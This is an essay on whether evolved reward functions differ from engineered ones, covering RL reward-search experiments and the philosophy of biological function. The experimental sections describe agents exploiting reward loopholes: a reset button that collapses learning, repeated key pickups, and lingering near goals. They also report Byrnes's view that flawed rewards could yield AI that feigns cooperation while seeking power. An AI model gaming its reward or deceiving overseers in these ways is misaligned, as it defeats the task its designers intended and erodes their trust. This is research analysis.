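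Random search did surprisingly well against evolution. On the two training tasks, neither planned test showed that the evolved reward was better than the random-search reward. The best three evolved candidates scored 0.68 to 0.71 during the search, but only 0.50 to 0.60 when retested. The best three random candidates scored 0.51 to 0.61 during the search and about 0.63 when retested. The evolution strategy had probably selected some candidates that had scored well by luck, as Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's searches had, although luck alone doesn't explain why the random candidates improved.

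Metoyer suspects that only four choices mattered, namely giving positive weights to picking up and to opening, and not letting either of the two needs refill. A random candidate gets each one right half the time, so about one in 16 would get all four right, or seven or eight out of 120 candidates.

The evolved reward beat the random one on KeyCorridor, but only one reward from each search reached the final comparison, and rerunning both searches might reverse the order. The result is good evidence that this evolved reward transfers to a new task, but weak evidence that evolution finds rewards that transfer better.

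### A shortcut that the search had never seen

Metoyer then gave agents with the evolved reward a free reset on DoorKey, as in the earlier study. Before the test, the protocol already included a prediction, based on the evolved numbers, that learning would collapse because resetting all four needs at the start would earn a positive reward of 0.64.

With the reset, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. The task reward alone had produced 0.286 on DoorKey, so adding the evolved reward was again worse than adding nothing.

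One button press removes almost all the guidance the evolved reward provides. The first pickup of an episode earns 0.16, the first drop 0.24 and the first door 0.10. None of these needs refills, so after a single reset they all stay empty until the episode ends, and neither the key nor the door earns anything. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions has about a 79% chance of pressing the button within ten steps, so most early episodes would contain almost no guidance, long before any agent had learned that pressing is rewarded.

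Late in training, the agents with a reset pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had acted at random, so they hadn't become fixated on it. They still mostly failed the task, but they satisfied their drives better than the agents without a reset, which solved it. The agents with a reset collected an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, almost the maximum of 0.640, while those without one collected 0.592.

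Selection on task performance didn't make this reward safe from tampering, though the test covered only one evolved reward, one learning method and one task. The collapse might be smaller with a learner that plans ahead, since pressing once and then finishing is worth far more than only pressing.

### Hand-tuned rewards and language models

Metoyer's two kinds of reward are easy to tell apart, but the boundary is much less clear in other work. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes the usual trial and error of reward design as a manual search by experts. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error. A hand-written reward is often the result of a small search in which a person both creates the variations and selects among them.

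Comparisons with hand-written rewards can therefore mislead if nobody tuned them. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's experiments are an example. The evolved schedules set the weights of the three extra rewards at five points during training, and they competed with three simple hand-written schedules:

| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved schedule for the task | 0.744 | 0.902 |
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
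| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Order of human development | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse of that order | 0 | 0.628 |

(These versions of the two tasks were smaller than Metoyer's, and the scores measure the reward earned after training, so the numbers aren't comparable between the studies.)

The hand-written schedules may have failed because they rewarded lingering near the goal. An agent that keeps turning beside the goal earns the reward for causing changes and most of the reward for being near the goal, and it loses both by finishing. An engineer who saw this would reduce the weights and try again. Each evolutionary search could test up to 180 schedules, while the hand-written ones seem to have had no such tuning. The results are good evidence for tuning the weights, but they don't show that evolution tunes them better than a person would.

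Ma and colleagues ran a much stronger test of hand-written rewards. Their system, Eureka, gave GPT-4, then a leading language model, a simulator's source code and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as short programs, and each was used to train a simulated robot. Eureka then sent the function with the best task score back to GPT-4, with a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 variations on it. Each search lasted five rounds, and Eureka ran five searches per task.

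The experts who designed the 29 tasks also wrote rewards for them. Eureka's rewards matched or beat theirs on 24 tasks, even though the training settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards. But Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task, and we don't know how many the experts tried. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen using Eureka's rewards and a sequence of progressively harder exercises.

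Eureka still selected rewards by how well they served a task that people had chosen. In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), rewards instead compete with one another, and training does not use the task's own reward. Each member of the population is a reward program together with a policy trained on it. The system scores every policy under every reward. A reward survives only if the policy trained on it scores higher under that reward than random behaviour and every other policy in the population.

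Suppose one agent is trained on a reward for running and another on a reward for jumping. If the runner scores higher than the jumper on the jumping reward, the jumping reward dies out. The rule therefore favours rewards that an agent can learn within the available training time and that require behaviour no other agent already shows, whether or not that behaviour is useful.

Two copies of a language model produce the offspring. One, the "Planner", processes the whole table of scores, picks up to three parents and describes a new behaviour in words. The other, the "Mutator", turns the description into code. In one run, the Planner described a smooth, fast backward gallop, and a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards.

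Bolouri and colleagues compared this method with one that had no Planner and one that wrote each reward without any parents. They ran each method three times in four simulated worlds and measured diversity by how differently the policies scored across the population's rewards. Final diversity was 0.38 with the Planner, 0.22 without it and 0.16 without parents. However, each population's diversity was measured with its own rewards, so these numbers aren't directly comparable.

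Testing evolved rewards on tasks that played no part in their selection gives fairer evidence. In a card world with no built-in goal, Bolouri and colleagues fixed ten tasks before evolution began, then trained a controller for each task to choose among 15 of the evolved policies. After 10,000 practice episodes, it won about 62% of comparisons with policies trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 episodes. Controllers using policies from the other two methods won 53% and 47%. The evolved rewards had thus produced skills that were useful for the new tasks, although the 10,000 episodes don't include the training that went into evolving those skills.

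A reward for galloping backwards fits the definition of an evolved drive, because no person wrote it and selection decided whether it survived. But its content began as an English description from a model trained on human writing. The choice of model also had a large effect. In the card world, the strongest of three models produced 62% more diversity than one of the others and 110% more than the other, under the same selection rule. Much of what appears in such a population may therefore come from the model that generates the variation, which draws on descriptions of behaviour in a way that biological mutation does not.

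Selection can also change the reward while the agent is still learning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, trained language models to write and to play characters, with another language model grading them. Every five training steps, a designer model could inspect recent responses and propose changes to the grading system. *EvoRS* compared the old and new versions on the same responses and kept the old one unless a change clearly helped. The trained models improved by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role play, more than with any of the four other methods tested.

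Li and colleagues argue that a reward that works at the start of training can stop working because the learner adapts to it. The learner may find ways to score well without doing what the designers intended, or its responses may become so similar in quality that the scores no longer distinguish them. Singh and colleagues' formula does not account for this if each candidate reward is a fixed rule for the agent's whole life, but a reward function that takes the agent's history into account could reward different behavior as the agent learns.

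### Finding rewards without evolution

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward function of that kind. It was a neural network that took the agent's entire history as input and was adjusted by gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. Gradient descent calculates in advance which small change to each number in the network should improve the score, whereas an evolutionary method makes a change and then tests whether the score improves.

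The calculation has two links. A change to the reward's parameters $\eta$ alters what the agent learns, and so its policy parameters $\theta$. The new policy then alters the total task reward over the agent's lifetime, $G$. The chain rule from calculus combines the two:

$$\frac{dG}{d\eta} = \frac{dG}{d\theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\eta}$$

Following this chain through thousands of learning steps would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues followed it for a limited number of steps and trained a second network to predict how much task reward would come later. Every simulated life began with a new random policy, so only the reward carried knowledge from one life to the next.

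In one world, a goal was hidden in a set of empty rooms and stayed in the same place for the agent's whole life of 200 episodes. The reward was learned without any evolution, and it acted like curiosity at first. It encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to the goal. It trained agents faster than a hand-written bonus for rarely visited places, which kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.

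In another world, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise going to the object that was still worth more. This made the agent less committed to its habits and quicker to adapt. In a third world, an agent needed a key to open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward behaved nearly optimally.

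These rewards also worked for agents they hadn't been trained with. Zheng and colleagues reversed the effects of the agents' movement actions, added diagonal moves and replaced the learning method, and the same reward still helped. A policy trained across many lives did better than the learned reward when nothing changed, because the agent could use it immediately. When the actions were reversed, the policy did badly because it still chose moves that suited the original actions.

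Useful drives can be found without evolution. Exhaustive search found one in Singh and colleagues' boxes world, random search found one in Metoyer's work, and gradient methods found them in these experiments.

Gradient methods can adjust a network with far more parameters than an exhaustive search could cover, but the researcher must be able to calculate how the reward affects learning. An evolutionary search needs only a final score, and selection by birth and death doesn't need even that. The choice of method can also affect the result, since different methods may stop at different rewards, as Metoyer's two searches did.

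### What people still decided

Every one of these searches took place inside limits that people had set. The table compares the main ones, along with two earlier studies.

| Study | What the reward could depend on | Allowed values or form | Learner | World | What selection favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, boxes world | Hunger and state of boxes | 54,000 sets of values from −1 to 1 | Q-learning | One grid with two boxes | Meals eaten |
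| Kanagawa and Doya, 2024 | Eating and effort | Two inherited weights | Policy updated every 1,024 steps | Walled area with food | Survival and births under set energy rules |
| *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* | Four generic events | Twelve numbers in a fixed formula | PPO | Two key-and-door tasks | Success rate during training |
| Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba | Three hand-written rewards | Fifteen numbers, no negative weights | PPO | Two grid tasks, searched separately | Task reward after training |
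| Zheng and colleagues | Agent's whole history | Weights of a neural network | Policy gradient | Small grid worlds | Task reward over a lifetime |
| Ma and colleagues | Variables in the simulator's code | Any working program | PPO | 29 robot tasks | Task score |
| Bolouri and colleagues | States, actions and some extra data | Any working program | Q-learning or PPO | Four simulated worlds | Best policy in the population on its own reward |

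The form of the reward has changed most. Early searches chose from short lists of numbers, while language models can write almost any program as the reward. The learner, the world and the selection rule stayed fixed in every study. In five of the seven studies, selection also depended on a score for a goal people had chosen, such as meals or completed tasks.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that searches of this kind have much in common with biological evolution. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes expects developers may well use an outer loop to find good settings, because trying many of them is sometimes the best way to make a trade-off. But in such a search, people have designed the learning algorithm, and the outer loop adjusts only a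 few parts of it. This describes Metoyer's twelve numbers well and programs written by a language model less well, though people still designed the learner that uses those programs.

Byrnes also wants people to get better at writing rewards deliberately. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points to the human brain, whose reward function leads to compassion and respect for norms, at least sometimes. If neuroscientists could work out how, engineers might have a starting point for AGI. Under this proposal, people would study the result of an evolutionary search they couldn't repeat, then write their own version.

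Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* argues that almost every reward function in the literature has a serious flaw, because it depends on what an AI does rather than on what it is thinking. He expects such rewards eventually to produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to seize power. If he is right, searching among reward functions that all have this flaw can't solve the problem unless someone first gives the search access to different information.

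A reader commenting on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that a very capable learner maximizing a single number in an open-ended world will tend towards extreme solutions, however cleverly the number is designed. Safety would then also depend on constraints, the learner's environment and people's ability to inspect the learner. This objection applies equally to a reward found by search. Metoyer's agents don't illustrate it, though, because they failed by learning too little. A more capable learner might have pressed the button once and gone on to the goal.

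### When selection can remove a loophole

In most comparisons, the reward based on better information about the task performed better. A person who knew which door mattered wrote the best reward for KeyCorridor. Where people had no such knowledge or hadn't used it, a search over hundreds of trials usually found a better reward than a first guess. Searches are therefore most useful when it is hard to know what to reward and testing a reward takes few resources.

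The evidence on robustness is thinner but suggests a similar rule. Metoyer's earlier study found a second loophole that needed no reset button. When the hand-written needs refilled quickly, at 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 DoorKey agents repeatedly picked up the key instead of solving the task. This loophole was available during the later search. Both winning rewards had a need for picking things up that never refilled, so repeated pickups soon earned nothing. Random candidates with this feature scored 0.176 on average, compared with 0.107 for the rest. Selection seems to have acted against a loophole that lowered scores during the search, but it could not act against the reset.

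The twelve numbers could also have encoded some protection against the reset. Suppose that picking up and opening each have a weight of 0.4, new views have a weight of zero, and dropping has a weight of −1 with no relief or refilling. The starting drive is then 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button. After it has picked up the key and opened the door, the penalty is 0.25. This protection might not be enough, because the penalty applies only to the first press in an episode, and that press would still remove any guidance the agent hadn't yet used. Repeating the search with the reset button present would show whether selection finds such a reward, or a better one.

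## Does a history of selection give a drive its own purpose?

Metoyer's tests compared what different rewards do, so they could not tell an evolved reward from an exact copy that an engineer typed in. According to an influential theory in the philosophy of biology, however, what a trait is for depends on its past. The theory supports the strongest argument that evolved drives have something that engineered drives lack:

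1. A trait is for something only if it exists because earlier instances of it had that effect.
2. Evolved drives meet this condition.
3. Engineered drives do not.

So only evolved drives have purposes of their own.

The argument depends on an unstated premise that a history of useful effects is sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for having a purpose. Millikan (1989) maintains this in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. If such a history were only necessary, it would follow that engineered drives have no purpose, but not that evolved drives have one.

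### What makes a heart for pumping

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but it is for pumping. Larry Wright, who developed the theory in 1973, put the difference into a formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses. The function of X is Z if

- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it results in Z.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and the thumping is a side effect. Wright meant the formula to cover artefacts as well as organs.

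The formula is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, so the formula makes conducting the current the purpose of his grip. Wright later conceded the point and added that the effect must be a "virtue", such as helping an organism survive. The formula may also wrongly exclude some cases, because a diseased heart that can't pump seems to fail the first condition.

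Millikan and Karen Neander dropped that condition and based functions on selection. Under Millikan's definition, first published in 1984, an item can get a "proper function" in two ways. It can be a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that had some effect, and exist because they had it. Or a device with a function of its own can produce the item as a means of performing that function, which gives the item a "derived" proper function. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) gives a narrower definition for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

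Both definitions leave room for malfunction. A heart that can't pump still descends from hearts that pumped, so pumping remains its function. A rival theory by Robert Cummins defines an item's function as what it contributes to how a larger system works. Under his theory, a heart that can't pump loses its function. Clouds also have the function of making rain in the water cycle, though they aren't for anything.

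Selection sets only a descriptive standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the theory don't think that anyone ought to do anything just because an organ has a function.

### Two agents with the same weights

Suppose two agents have the same body and learning method. Each gains 5 points of reward for every item of food and loses 1 for every unit of movement. One agent inherited these weights from a long line of foragers, much as Kanagawa and Doya's agents inherited theirs, while an engineer typed them into the other.

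The agents differ in why they have their weights. The evolved agent has a positive weight for food because ancestors with such weights learned to eat and left more descendants. If food had harmed those ancestors, the weight would probably be negative. The engineered agent has a positive weight because an engineer wanted it to look for food.

Under the same conditions and with the same chance events, the two agents will behave identically from now on. They will learn at the same speed, make the same mistakes and react in the same way to an unfamiliar food. If both can reproduce, their descendants will also evolve in the same way. After enough generations of selection for eating, the engineered agent's descendants will have food weights with a selected function, even if the weight is still 5.

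The agents may also differ in what counts as a malfunction. Suppose all the food turns poisonous but still registers as food. Both agents keep eating it and die. The evolved agent's food weight exists because it kept agents fed, and it no longer does, so it has malfunctioned. The engineered agent's weight has also malfunctioned if the engineer wanted an agent that could feed itself. But if the engineer wanted a machine to clear away poison, the weight has worked as intended.

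Something can fail without malfunctioning. A healthy heart can't keep a drowning swimmer alive, but we wouldn't call the heart defective. The food weight might likewise be sound and fail only because of its surroundings.

Even a complete history might not settle whether the weight has failed. Philosophers have argued for decades about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. In a frog's natural surroundings these are usually nutritious. Ancestral frogs got fed by detecting them, so both the detecting and the feeding helped the mechanism to spread. In Neander's view, the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving. The system can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so.

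The food weight raises the same problem, because it rewards the agent for each item it eats, regardless of how much energy the item supplies. After the food turns poisonous, the weight still serves its purpose if that purpose is to make agents eat whatever registers as food, but not if it is to keep up their energy.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy. Davidson concludes, in a passage quoted in Millikan's *On Swampkinds*, that the replica has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes.

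Millikan reaches a similar conclusion about functions. On her account, if a cosmic accident produced your double, its heart would not be for pumping blood, and scratching an itch would have no function. Many people find this hard to accept because the double's heart pumps as well as yours and keeps the double alive in the same way, so it seems that a trait can be for something without any history.

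Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which competent speakers can mistake for gold. In the real world, nothing as complicated as a person has ever appeared without a history of selection, so useful present features are a reliable sign of function, but they don't constitute it. Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water, and doesn't think imaginary cases can refute it. Neander defends the theory as an analysis of a concept that biologists use, so Neander can't set such cases aside as easily.

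Millikan's reply is less convincing for software, because anyone can copy a reward function with a few keystrokes, whereas producing a person's double would take a miracle. In software, the sign can therefore routinely occur without the thing it is supposed to indicate.

Somebody made the engineered agent for a purpose, so it isn't a true Swampman. A closer match would be an agent whose weights were set by a random number generator that happened to pick 5 and −1. Metoyer's random search drew its candidates in much this way. On Millikan's theory, a newly drawn reward has no purpose, however well it works.

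Evolved drives start in a similar way. The first mutant with a positive food weight can learn to eat just as its descendants will, but its weight doesn't exist because of anything earlier positive weights did. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) takes the middle position that Swampman's internal states can come to have content, provided that the right kind of causal explanation accounts for the continued presence of the structures behind them. On a similar view of functions, the mutant's food weight might acquire a function during the mutant's life, because eating keeps the mutant and its weight in existence.

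Some things have the right history but no apparent purpose. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, discusses two examples from the philosopher Mark Bedau. In one, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and is pinned there by the backwash it creates. The stick stays because it creates the backwash, but creating the backwash isn't its purpose. This is a problem for Wright's formula, though not for Millikan's definition, since the stick isn't a copy of anything. Bedau's other example does challenge Millikan's definition. Clay crystals are simple structures that replicate, and Bedau argues that they can meet the conditions for natural selection, yet few people would say that they have purposes.

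These cases don't show that selected functions are unreal. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a genuine note only in its origin, but that difference is real. Many philosophers of biology now accept several notions of function for different kinds of explanation, one of which requires a history of selection. We would need a further reason to think that this is the only kind of purpose a drive can have.

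### Breeding, scores and simulated births

Most evolved rewards in the research literature come from searches with a stated fitness function. These searches resemble dog breeding, because a person decides what counts as success. If breeding can't give a trait a function, very few evolved rewards have one.

Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that breeding and natural selection differ only in degree. Breeders often speed up the process by planning which variations to produce, but in both cases a trait becomes common because of its effects. Eaton's example is the Basset Hound's long ears, which have kept their shape but changed function. Breeders first favoured them because they trapped scent while the dog tracked small game. Today most breeders want mild, appealing pets, and they keep the long ears because people find them cute.

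The same thing could happen to a robot vacuum cleaner's reward for dust. Suppose the factory first keeps this reward because it leads to clean floors. Later the factory ranks its robots by how well they collect samples for an allergy laboratory, and selects the same reward again. By Eaton's reasoning, the reward's purpose is now to collect samples, although neither the reward value nor the robot's behavior has changed.

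If breeding counts as selection, an evolved drive's function can depend on what somebody else wants, which makes it less plausible that the purpose is the drive's own. Some philosophers insist on selection that nobody intends, because they want to use functions to explain how thoughts can be about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this explanation would be circular if the functions depended on someone's intentions.

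A defender of the argument could set the same condition for drives. A fitness function that scores clean floors would then fail, because it exists only to serve the people who run the factory. Selection by birth and death might pass, since Kanagawa and Doya, for example, didn't design their world to produce a particular drive. But with this condition, the argument would no longer apply to most evolved rewards.

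It is also debatable whether copying inside a computer counts as reproduction. Neander's definition, taken literally, covers only organisms. Millikan's is much broader. It applies to words, customs and screwdrivers, and its requirement of copying doesn't rule out a computer. A simulated agent's reward weights are really copied, even though its death is only a change in a program. The number 5 is stored in a particular part of the computer's memory because earlier copies of that number affected which other numbers the program copied.

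If this is right, a simulated food weight has a real function, but perhaps a modest one. The computer contains no food, and the weight survived because it raised a variable that the programmer named "energy". If copying with selection is enough for a function, then even clay crystals could have functions, and having one is weak evidence that a thing has purposes in any richer sense.

An evolved drive can also lack a selected function. A trait has one only if selection favoured it for some effect, and some traits spread by chance. The liking for poison in many of Kanagawa and Doya's agents may be an example. The exact size of a weight also lacks a selected function when many sizes work equally well, as they did for the bonus in the box world.

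### Engineers also keep what works

The claim that engineered drives lack the right history is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose an engineer sets the weight on food in a robot's reward function to 1, and the robot starves. At 20, the robot wears out its wheels rushing about. At 5 it forages well, so the engineer copies that weight into the next thousand robots. They have that weight because an earlier robot foraged well with it, which is the kind of history the theory requires. Most reward designers work by this sort of trial and error.

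Eaton thinks all artefacts get their functions in this way. The table fork developed from two-pronged forks for carving and serving, as people copied versions that were better at carrying food to the mouth. People also use forks to whisk eggs, but that isn't why they keep making them. An inventor's intention doesn't determine what an artefact is for. Thomas Edison didn't intend the phonograph for musical entertainment, but that soon became its function, because it was why people kept producing and improving phonographs.

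In the early twentieth century, the French philosopher Edmond Goblot defined functions as selected effects, and he counted both natural selection and intelligent design as selection (Garson, 2020, *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*).

Garson has also argued that selection doesn't always require copying. If a process keeps some items and discards others because of their effects, the survivors can have functions. Garson had brain connections in mind, and Garson (2016) develops the idea into a "generalized selected effects theory". A defender might reply that the engineer's first successful robot has no ancestors with a weight of 5, but on this view the weight could acquire a function simply because the engineer kept it. So could the winner of Metoyer's random search, which had no ancestors either.

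The claim about engineered drives is most defensible for a weight that an engineer sets once and never tests. Even then, the weight may have what Millikan calls a derived function. Millikan holds that the function of an intention is to bring about what is intended. On this view, if the engineer sets the weight to 5 in order to build a forager, the weight inherits the function of making the robot forage. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, takes a related position, that an artefact's function depends on both intentions and reproduction.

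The claim holds only if we exclude derived functions, selection by designers and perhaps selection without copying. It would be hard to exclude selection by designers but accept selection by a stated fitness function. A program that tests twelve rewards and keeps the best one does what an engineer does by hand, and in both cases a person decided what "best" means.

### Would artefacts have a good of their own?

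The argument concludes that evolved drives have purposes "of their own", but the theory of selected functions doesn't explain this phrase. One way to give the phrase a meaning is to ask whether a history of selection makes things good or bad for whatever has that history. Something has a good of its own, in this sense, if things can benefit or harm it regardless of anyone else's interests. For example, acid seems bad for a tree even if nobody cares about the tree.

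Many environmental ethicists think that organisms have a good of their own and artefacts don't. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls this a central dogma of the field and points out that synthetic biology challenges it by producing things that are both organisms and artefacts.

John Basl and Ronald Sandler, whose work Moosavi examines, argue that a tree has ends because selection favoured its features for certain effects, and that whatever promotes those ends is good for the tree. People also select the features of artefacts for their effects, so Basl and Sandler accept that knives and computers have a good of their own too.

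They considered two objections to this conclusion. The first is that artefacts exist only for our use, but people breed sheep for their own use too, and breaking a sheep's legs is still bad for the sheep. The second is that we can explain an artefact's ends only by mentioning somebody else's intentions, but the same can be true of a person whose parents shaped their ambitions, and those ambitions are still the person's own.

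If Basl and Sandler are right, the engineered agent's drive is as much its own as the evolved agent's. Although the engineer's intentions explain why the agent seeks food, the agent is still the one seeking it.

Basl doesn't conclude that we have duties to computers, because he thinks interests that rest only on selected ends generally have no moral importance. For the same reason, he thinks a tree's interests don't matter morally. A review of his later book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a dilemma for people who believe that all living things deserve moral consideration. They can either give up the idea that plants have a welfare or extend moral status to many things that, Basl thinks, nobody wants to include.

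Moosavi rejects an earlier step in the reasoning. A history of selection explains why something exists, but it doesn't follow that the thing has ends or that anything is good for it. Bedau's clay crystals have such a history, yet it is hard to see how anything could benefit them. Moosavi also points out that the thing with the function may not be the one that benefits. Eyes are for seeing, but sight benefits the animal, not its eyes, which have no interests. Similarly, a food weight could have the function of getting an agent fed without anything being good for the weight.

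Moosavi proposes that we can call something a function only if we assume that it benefits someone. A car makes noise and carries people, but only carrying people is its function, because that is the effect people want. Without us, a car would have no functions. A sheep bred for its wool would still have ends, such as staying alive, that don't depend on our interests. This proposal treats value as something that we can't reduce to causes and effects, and Moosavi acknowledges that many philosophers of biology reject this view.

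Under Moosavi's proposal, whether being fed is good for either of the two agents does not depend on ancestry. If it is good for the evolved agent, it should be just as good for an engineered agent with the same body and needs. A thousand generations of selection would not by themselves make it good for either one.

### Which drives have selected functions

The argument establishes a difference between drives that were kept for their effects and drives that were not, but each group includes both evolved and engineered drives.

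| Reward weight | Does it have a selected function? |
|---|---|
| Food weight that spread through births and deaths | Yes, if simulated copying counts |
| Liking for poison that spread by chance | No |
| Dust weight that won under a fitness score | Yes, if breeding counts |
| Food weight that an engineer tested and kept | Yes, if selection by designers counts |
| Untested weight that an engineer typed in for a purpose | Only a derived one |
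| Untested weight that an engineer typed in by mistake | No |

If we know a drive's selected function, we know what the drive did in the past and under what conditions, which is some evidence about where it will work again. An engineer's test records can supply the same kind of evidence. In both cases, the history adds nothing to what the drive does now, and it doesn't by itself make the purpose the agent's own.

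## Whose purposes does a drive serve?

A robot vacuum cleaner's reward for dust serves people who want clean floors. This suggests another argument that an engineered drive isn't the agent's own, based on whose ends the drive serves rather than on its past effects. An agent's reward function is what drives it, and a drive that somebody installs to serve their own ends isn't the agent's own. Engineers install drives this way and evolution doesn't, so only evolved drives are the agent's own.

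### Is reward what the agent is after?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it is usually a mistake to describe agents that learn by adjusting a policy as wanting reward. These include agents that use PPO, the method in Metoyer's experiments. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network had just led to the action, such as a tendency to reach for anything that looks like rubbish. If nothing in the network concerned the button, the presses don't strengthen any tendency to seek the button, so the robot learns to pursue rubbish rather than the reward that trained it.

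For Turner, an agent optimises reward only if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that training need not produce such agents, even though it favours whatever collects the most reward, because it favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking the goal or seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Evolution likewise selected our ancestors for fitness without producing people who pursue fitness.

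People are also the hardest case for this view. Turner admits that some people care strongly about reward itself, and that most people would probably choose the pleasure if they had to choose between a pizza and the pleasure of eating it.

Writers also disagree about how many learning methods the argument covers. A forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the real target for a broad range of them. Sorg's birds seem to be an example, because they compared plans by the reward each would bring. A change in the reward function would therefore have changed their plans immediately. A robot that has only learned a policy would keep its old habits until further training altered them.

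If Turner is right, an engineer who writes a reward function writes only part of the drive, because the agent's experience produces much of it. The same is true of an evolved reward function. Kanagawa and Doya's prey inherited a penalty for seeing predators, but each one still had to learn how to respond. The difference between reward and goal is therefore no reason to treat engineered drives differently from evolved ones.

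### Reward as evidence

De Font-Réaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what reward corresponds to in people. In the standard model, a single number does two jobs. Suppose that a mouse hears a sound, $s$, and then finds cheese, $s'$. A common method called temporal-difference learning changes the value $V$ of the sound by

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s)$$

If the mouse expected nothing and the cheese gives a reward $r$ of 1, then $\delta$ is 1 and the value of the sound rises from 0 to 1. The mouse is estimating future reward, and the reward it receives corrects that estimate.

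De Font-Réaulx doubts that anything in people both corrects our estimates and serves as our aim. Inborn signals from food, sex and injury are simple enough to correct our estimates. But if they were also our aim, love and science would just be ways of getting them, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced them.

Another view identifies reward with achieving the goals people acquire, such as proving a theorem. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) describe how people assign value to new and abstract outcomes depending on their goals, although this takes mental effort and makes learning less efficient. De Font-Réaulx objects that acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning already requires something to aim at.

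De Font-Réaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to increase. The light that reaches your retina helps you judge how far away a tree is, but your judgement is about the tree, not the light. In the same way, the appeal of a doughnut is evidence that it is worth eating, but reading that it contains 600 calories can make you want it less.

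The mouse's learning rule still works on this account if the signal, $o$, is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[o \mid s, a, s'] = u(s, a, s')$$

Here $u$ is the basic value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in $s'$. Learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar. An agent that understood that the signal is only evidence of basic value would have no reason to press a button that produced the signal and nothing else.

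If people work like this, all our motives aim at the same quantity, and our inherited pleasures are only clues to it. This goes further than Singh and colleagues' continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. An engineered agent with the same design could treat its reward as evidence from its engineer, and discount it if it proved unreliable.

The agents in evolutionary experiments are much simpler. A Q-learning agent's estimates are of future reward, so its reward isn't evidence about anything else it represents. A liking for poison can lower the fitness of Kanagawa and Doya's agents, but it can't mislead them about their fitness, because they have no estimate of it. The claim that an agent's reward function is what drives it is most plausible for agents that choose actions by estimated reward, such as Q-learners and Sorg's birds. It is equally plausible whether a person or evolution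 set the reward.

### A robot with a sleeping owner

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that engineered and evolved drives were much more alike than they may seem, even though only engineers appear to install drives for their own ends.

The dispute began with the question of how anything can be about something else, which philosophers call intentionality. The sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon only because people use it to talk about him. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle holds that the "derived" intentionality of language rests on the "intrinsic" intentionality of the mind and brain, which others call original. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain how people extend this distinction to goals. A chess computer has the goal of beating its opponent, but only because people built it to play. A robot's drive for clean floors would be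 derived in the same way.

Dennett replied with a story about a robot, first published in 1987 in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them.

Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which retells the story, compares a fixed installation with a giant robot that carries the capsule. The installation is simpler, but it can't move if somebody decides to build a motorway through it, so you build the robot. Because you will be asleep, the robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots too, so yours must work out when to cooperate and whom to trust. It will set itself many goals, all subsidiary to keeping you alive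 until 2401.

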